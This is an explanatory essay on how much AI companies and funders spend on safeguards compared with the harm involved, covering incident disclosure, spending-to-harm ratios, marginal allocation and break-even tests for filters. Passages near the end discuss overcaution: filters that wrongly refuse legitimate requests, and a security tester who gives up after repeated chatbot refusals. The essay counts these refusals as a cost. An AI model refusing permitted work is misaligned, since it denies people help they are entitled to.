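Much of that improvement may come from general wording. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed," for example, counts as a warning about many kinds of failure. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

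Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Companies disclosed no matching risk for 42% of fraud incidents, which fits this explanation because victims bear most of the loss and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. The copyright calculation also counts a harm only when the company pays for it.

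We can learn little from these results about safeguards against misuse. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the comparison, which includes only incidents where a listed company provided or deployed the system. This leaves out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet. Disclosure also isn't the same as spending, because a company can spend heavily on a risk it never mentions to investors, or warn them about a risk without doing anything to reduce it.

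### Trying to compute a ratio

Dividing spending by harm requires figures for the same risk over the same period. No area has fully matching figures, but cybercrime and biological attacks have enough data for a rough attempt. For cybercrime, the table uses the $67.9 billion a year in harm that Anterola and colleagues expect AI to add if anyone can use a model like Claude Mythos Preview. For biology, it uses the roughly $100 billion a year from Righetti's model of lone attackers with a very capable AI.

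| Area | What counts as spending | Amount per year | Spending per $100 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hewlett's new program | $20 million | 3 cents |
| Cyber | Hewlett's program and OpenAI's $1 billion, if OpenAI spends it all in one year | $1.02 billion | $1.50 |
| Cyber | All cybersecurity spending worldwide | $100 billion | $147 |
| Biology | Philanthropy aimed at catastrophic pandemics | $40 million | 4 cents |
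| Biology | US government spending on biosecurity | $24 billion | $24 |

The cyber ratio varies 5,000-fold depending on what counts as spending. The two lowest figures, 3 and 4 cents, are close by coincidence and don't show that philanthropists have balanced the two risks. Both harm estimates are highly uncertain and describe hypothetical releases. Recorded harm can't replace them because no harm from AI-assisted biological attacks has been recorded.

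Another problem with the worldwide cyber figure is that the same $100 billion affects both sides of the ratio, because the GovAI damage total behind the $67.9 billion already includes it.

These ratios can't show that one area gets too much money and another too little, but the data do support a narrower comparison within philanthropy. Hewlett's $20 million a year is about 1% of what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Some of those funders also pay for work on AI and hacking, so the true share is higher, but Paris Peace Forum could barely find such work in earlier totals. Criminals already use AI in attacks that cost victims money every day, while no AI-assisted biological attack has been recorded. Philanthropic money for AI safety has therefore not followed recorded harm, which may be reasonable if donors care more about disasters that haven't happened yet.

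## Should spending be proportional to the share of harm?

Suppose chatbot-written messages cause 95% of the losses from AI-assisted fraud, and cloned voices cause the other 5%. Splitting the safety budget 95 to 5 would usually be a mistake, because those shares measure only the size of each problem, and a budget should also depend on how much of each problem the next dollar would prevent.

### Where the next dollar should go

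The standard rule, given in *The National Strategy for Homeland Security* (US government, 2002), is to keep moving money to more productive uses until an extra dollar reduces risk by the same amount wherever it is spent.

To derive it, let H be the yearly harm in an area and c(x) the coverage that x dollars buy there. One more dollar prevents H × c′(x) of harm, where c′(x) is the extra coverage per dollar. If that comes to $3 in one area and $2 in another, moving a dollar to the better area prevents another $1 of harm at no extra cost. Each move narrows the gap, because people normally use the cheapest measures first. Moving money stops helping when:

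H₁ × c₁′(x₁) = H₂ × c₂′(x₂)

An area should get nothing if its first dollar would prevent less harm than the last dollar spent elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the total budget, which should grow until the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm.

In the fraud example, say scam messages cause $950 million of losses and cloned voices cause $50 million, and AI companies have another $10 million to spend. They have filtered scam messages for years, so each extra million spent there prevents only $2.5 million of losses. They have done almost nothing about cloned voices. The first million spent there pays for checking that speakers agreed to have their voices cloned, which prevents 10% of the voice losses, or $5 million. Each further million prevents 10% of the remaining voice losses.

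The seventh million dollars spent on voices prevents $2.7 million of losses, but the eighth would prevent only $2.4 million. The companies should therefore spend $7 million on voices and $3 million on messages, which would prevent $33.6 million of losses, compared with $26.3 million under a proportional split. Voices should get 70% of the new money even though they account for 5% of the harm, but the companies may still spend far more on messages in total.

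Governments don't always follow the rule. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) describes how Congress distributed money for emergency preparedness after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Congress divided more than a third of it equally among the states and the rest by population, regardless of how many likely targets each state had.

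Expected losses can be a poor guide to spending even within one company. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains a model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, using an imaginary manufacturer that protects its databases in steps of $1 million. Three of its cases are databases worth $100 million each:

| Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $4 million |
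| 60% | $60 million | $4 million |
| 80% | $80 million | $3 million |

The database with the largest expected loss gets the least money. The example assumes that basic protection works especially well on the most exposed databases, so spending a fourth million dollars on that database would save only about $0.6 million.

### When a proportional split is right

Proportional spending is best if each doubling of the money spent in an area prevents the same fraction of that area's harm. For an area with harm H and spending x, the harm prevented is then H × k × ln(x) plus a constant, where k is the same in every area. One more dollar prevents kH / x, and the best split makes this equal across areas, so x must be proportional to H. An area with 19 times the harm of another should get 19 times the money.

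This pattern of returns has some basis in practice. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that fields with many unrelated problems tend to have roughly logarithmic returns, because people solve the cheap and valuable problems first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the US has grown steadily while spending on them has grown exponentially. But Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. Some AI safeguards are very new, so a proportional split would probably give them too little.

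Small changes in the curve also matter. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, it used a curve on which the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, in proportion to 1 / x^0.375, where x is the amount spent. If safety spending followed that curve, an area with twice the harm should get 2^(1/0.375) ≈ 6.3 times as much money.

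### How much harm justifies a safeguard?

A safeguard pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth at least as much as its cost:

break-even harm = yearly cost / coverage

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this kind of test to terrorism. By 2009 the US was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra money prevented 45% of the losses that terrorists would otherwise have caused, which they considered generous. For attacks that do $100 million of damage each, the number needed to justify the spending is:

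$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four attacks a day, each about as damaging as the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have been. For attacks as costly as those of 2001, at $200 billion each, the figure is nearly one a year. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in spending was excessive, although particular measures it funded might still be worth the money.

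As an AI example, suppose a filter costs $50 million a year. The coverage figures below are the central estimate from the earlier invented example and the lowest and highest results from changing one input.

| Coverage | Break-even harm per year | Net benefit if harm is $300 million | If harm is $2 billion | If harm is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | $7.1 billion | −$48 million | −$36 million | $90 million |
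| 3.5% | $1.4 billion | −$40 million | $20 million | $650 million |
| 9.3% | $540 million | −$22 million | $136 million | $1.8 billion |

If the harm is $20 billion a year, the filter is worth having at any of these coverage values, and if it is $300 million, the filter is worth having at none of them. Measuring coverage more precisely can change the decision only if the harm is between $540 million and $7.1 billion a year.

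The test can also show how much to pay for a better measurement. Suppose the harm is $2 billion a year, and coverage is equally likely to be 0.7% or 9.3%. The company should run the filter, because the average net benefit is $50 million a year. If it knew the true coverage, it could drop the filter in the 0.7% case and avoid losing $36 million a year. That case has a 50% chance, so a perfect measurement would be worth $18 million a year.

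The cost should include the burden on legitimate users. If the filter wrongly refuses 2 million requests a year and each refusal wastes $10 worth of a user's time, the total cost rises to $70 million. At 3.5% coverage, the break-even harm is then $2 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little. A filter that prevents $70 million of harm saves the company $3.5 million if 5% of those losses would have fallen on it, through lawsuits or lost customers. *Investing in Cybersecurity* makes the same point about data breaches, whose costs fall partly on other people and businesses.

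A safeguard can prevent more harm than it costs even if part of its budget is poorly spent. For example, a $50 million filter might prevent $70 million of harm, with the last $20 million of spending accounting for only $5 million of that. The company should then keep a $30 million version. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the best amount to spend on protecting a database never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for two broad classes of relationships between spending and protection, though other researchers have found exceptions.

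For biology, the size of the harm is often harder to estimate than the coverage. In Righetti's scenario, lone attackers with a very capable AI would cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $122 billion at the US government's value per life. A $1 billion filter would pay for itself if it covered 0.8% of that harm. The break-even coverage would be 9.5% at the low end of Righetti's range for deaths and 0.04% at the high end.

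Some analysts calculate the cost per life saved instead of putting a price on the harm. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the increase in federal homeland security spending cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved, compared with a regulatory goal of $1 million to $10 million. The $1 billion biology filter would have to save 100 lives a year to meet the upper end of that goal.

### Reasons to spend more than recorded harm supports

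The harm in the break-even test should be expected future harm, which can be far larger than anything on record. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), shows how far this reasoning can go. Jones considers the risk that AI causes human extinction, and derives a formula for the best fraction of GDP, s, to spend on reducing it:

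s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The effectiveness of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, and considers a risk of 1% a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 puts the best spending at about 1.8% of GDP, even if nobody places any value on future generations.

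Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject a common argument based on the huge number of people who may live in the future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today that a democratic government could not impose.

Jones's calculation is weakest in its estimate of effectiveness, which plays the same role as coverage and is just as poorly measured. If effectiveness were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the best level of spending would drop to 0.18% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the best level averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. But Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. A large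 possible catastrophe therefore doesn't justify a budget unless someone can also name a measure that works.

Fast progress is another reason to spend early. If a harm doubles every year and a safeguard takes two years to build, a company that plans for today's harm will face four times as much when the safeguard is ready. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its 2025 announcement of stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards aim to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from taking its weights. Anthropic hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them, but turned them on anyway so that it could test and refine them before they became necessary. The early spending therefore has value beyond the harm it prevents in its first year.

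In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI argues from the severity of the harm. It says it is not "acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It acknowledges that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. The argument from severity is a good reason not to use zero recorded attacks as the estimate of harm, but it doesn't settle how much to spend.

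Irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting, even when acting now looks worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $300 million of benefits, $50 million of them in the first year, but has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage. Publishing now has an expected value of $100 million. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of $225 million, because there is a 90% chance that the model is safe and can still bring the remaining $250 million of benefits.

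If the company could instead withdraw the model after the first year, with only $200 million in damage done by then, publishing now would be worth $255 million, more than waiting. The case for delay depends on the release being irreversible and on the company learning something useful while it waits. *The Economics of Homeland Security Expenditures* (Farrow, 2007) also treats irreversibility, uncertainty and false alarms as parts of the spending decision.

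### Reasons for caution

A large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any budget. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a safeguard would prevent 1% of that expected harm. The safeguard is worth up to $100 million a year if the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, but only up to $1 million if the chance is one in a million. We cannot distinguish between these two probabilities using records of past events.

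Mueller and Stewart found that US officials often gave too little weight to the probability of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security frequently scored possible targets out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could still get 80 points out of 100. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it ranked risks by their worst outcome alone.

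Mueller and Stewart calculate that a nuclear bomb in New York, with losses of $5 trillion, would justify the extra $75 billion a year if it would otherwise happen once every 30 years. But they argue that anyone who expects such an attack should spend on preventing nuclear terrorism specifically, not on protection in general. By the same logic, fear of an engineered epidemic could justify an expensive virology filter or DNA screening, but not stricter refusals on every subject.

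Skeptics also rely on decades of data that show no growth in terrorists' ability to do damage, and they ask anyone who expects a sudden change to explain why. The large improvement in AI agents between 2025 and 2026 is now a good reason to expect one in hacking, but the evidence of a change in biology is weaker.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that argues for defenses outside the model, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the cost-benefit approach to AI catastrophes. They argue that analysts often don't know whether a restriction would reduce harm or increase it. For example, making models useless for finding software flaws would hurt the people who fix them, while determined attackers could train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

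In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on what AI companies can release require an especially strong justification, because they respond to harm that hasn't happened and burden people who didn't cause it. The limits may also gain only a few months before open models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of DNA orders.

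History partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made these programs a core part of their work. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to take down major shopping sites. A few months' delay could prevent a lot of that damage if defenders used the time well. Their general preference for outside defenses also can't replace the marginal rule. Testing a hospital's network may prevent more harm per dollar than improving a chatbot's filter, but someone still has to compare the two and count the hospital's costs, even though no AI company pays them.

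The burden on honest users is also easy to underestimate. Anthropic says its safeguards may occasionally affect legitimate requests and need extra computing power. OpenAI trains its models to withhold detailed laboratory steps from the general public, including people with good reasons to ask. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that longer airport security delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year because some travelers drove instead of flying. Similarly, a security tester who gives up on a chatbot after repeated refusals may leave a flaw unfixed, and the company's records would show only the blocked requests.

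Money spent on a frightening risk can't be spent on an ordinary one. By 2008, US homeland security spending exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion, according to a figure that Mueller and Stewart cite. They also cite estimates that $2 billion for vaccination and nutrition programs in poor countries could save 1.5 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a similar imbalance within AI policy. They think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, job losses, discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press will be far more important than catastrophes.

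Political incentives may make the imbalance worse. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who supports more security can never be proven wrong. The politician can claim that the measures worked if no attack happens, or that the country needed more of them if one does. AI companies may face similar pressure, since the news would cover an attack planned with a chatbot but not a chatbot's mistaken refusal to help a biology student.

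The two sides agree on more of the spending than you would expect from their arguments. OpenAI supports DNA screening and early detection of new pathogens alongside its own filters, and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out plans to help outside developers build defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan also support screening. These measures would be useful even if AI added little to the risk, so it makes sense to fund them before anyone can measure AI's share. Estimates of that share matter more for strict filters and limits on release, which burden honest users even if no attacker ever appears.
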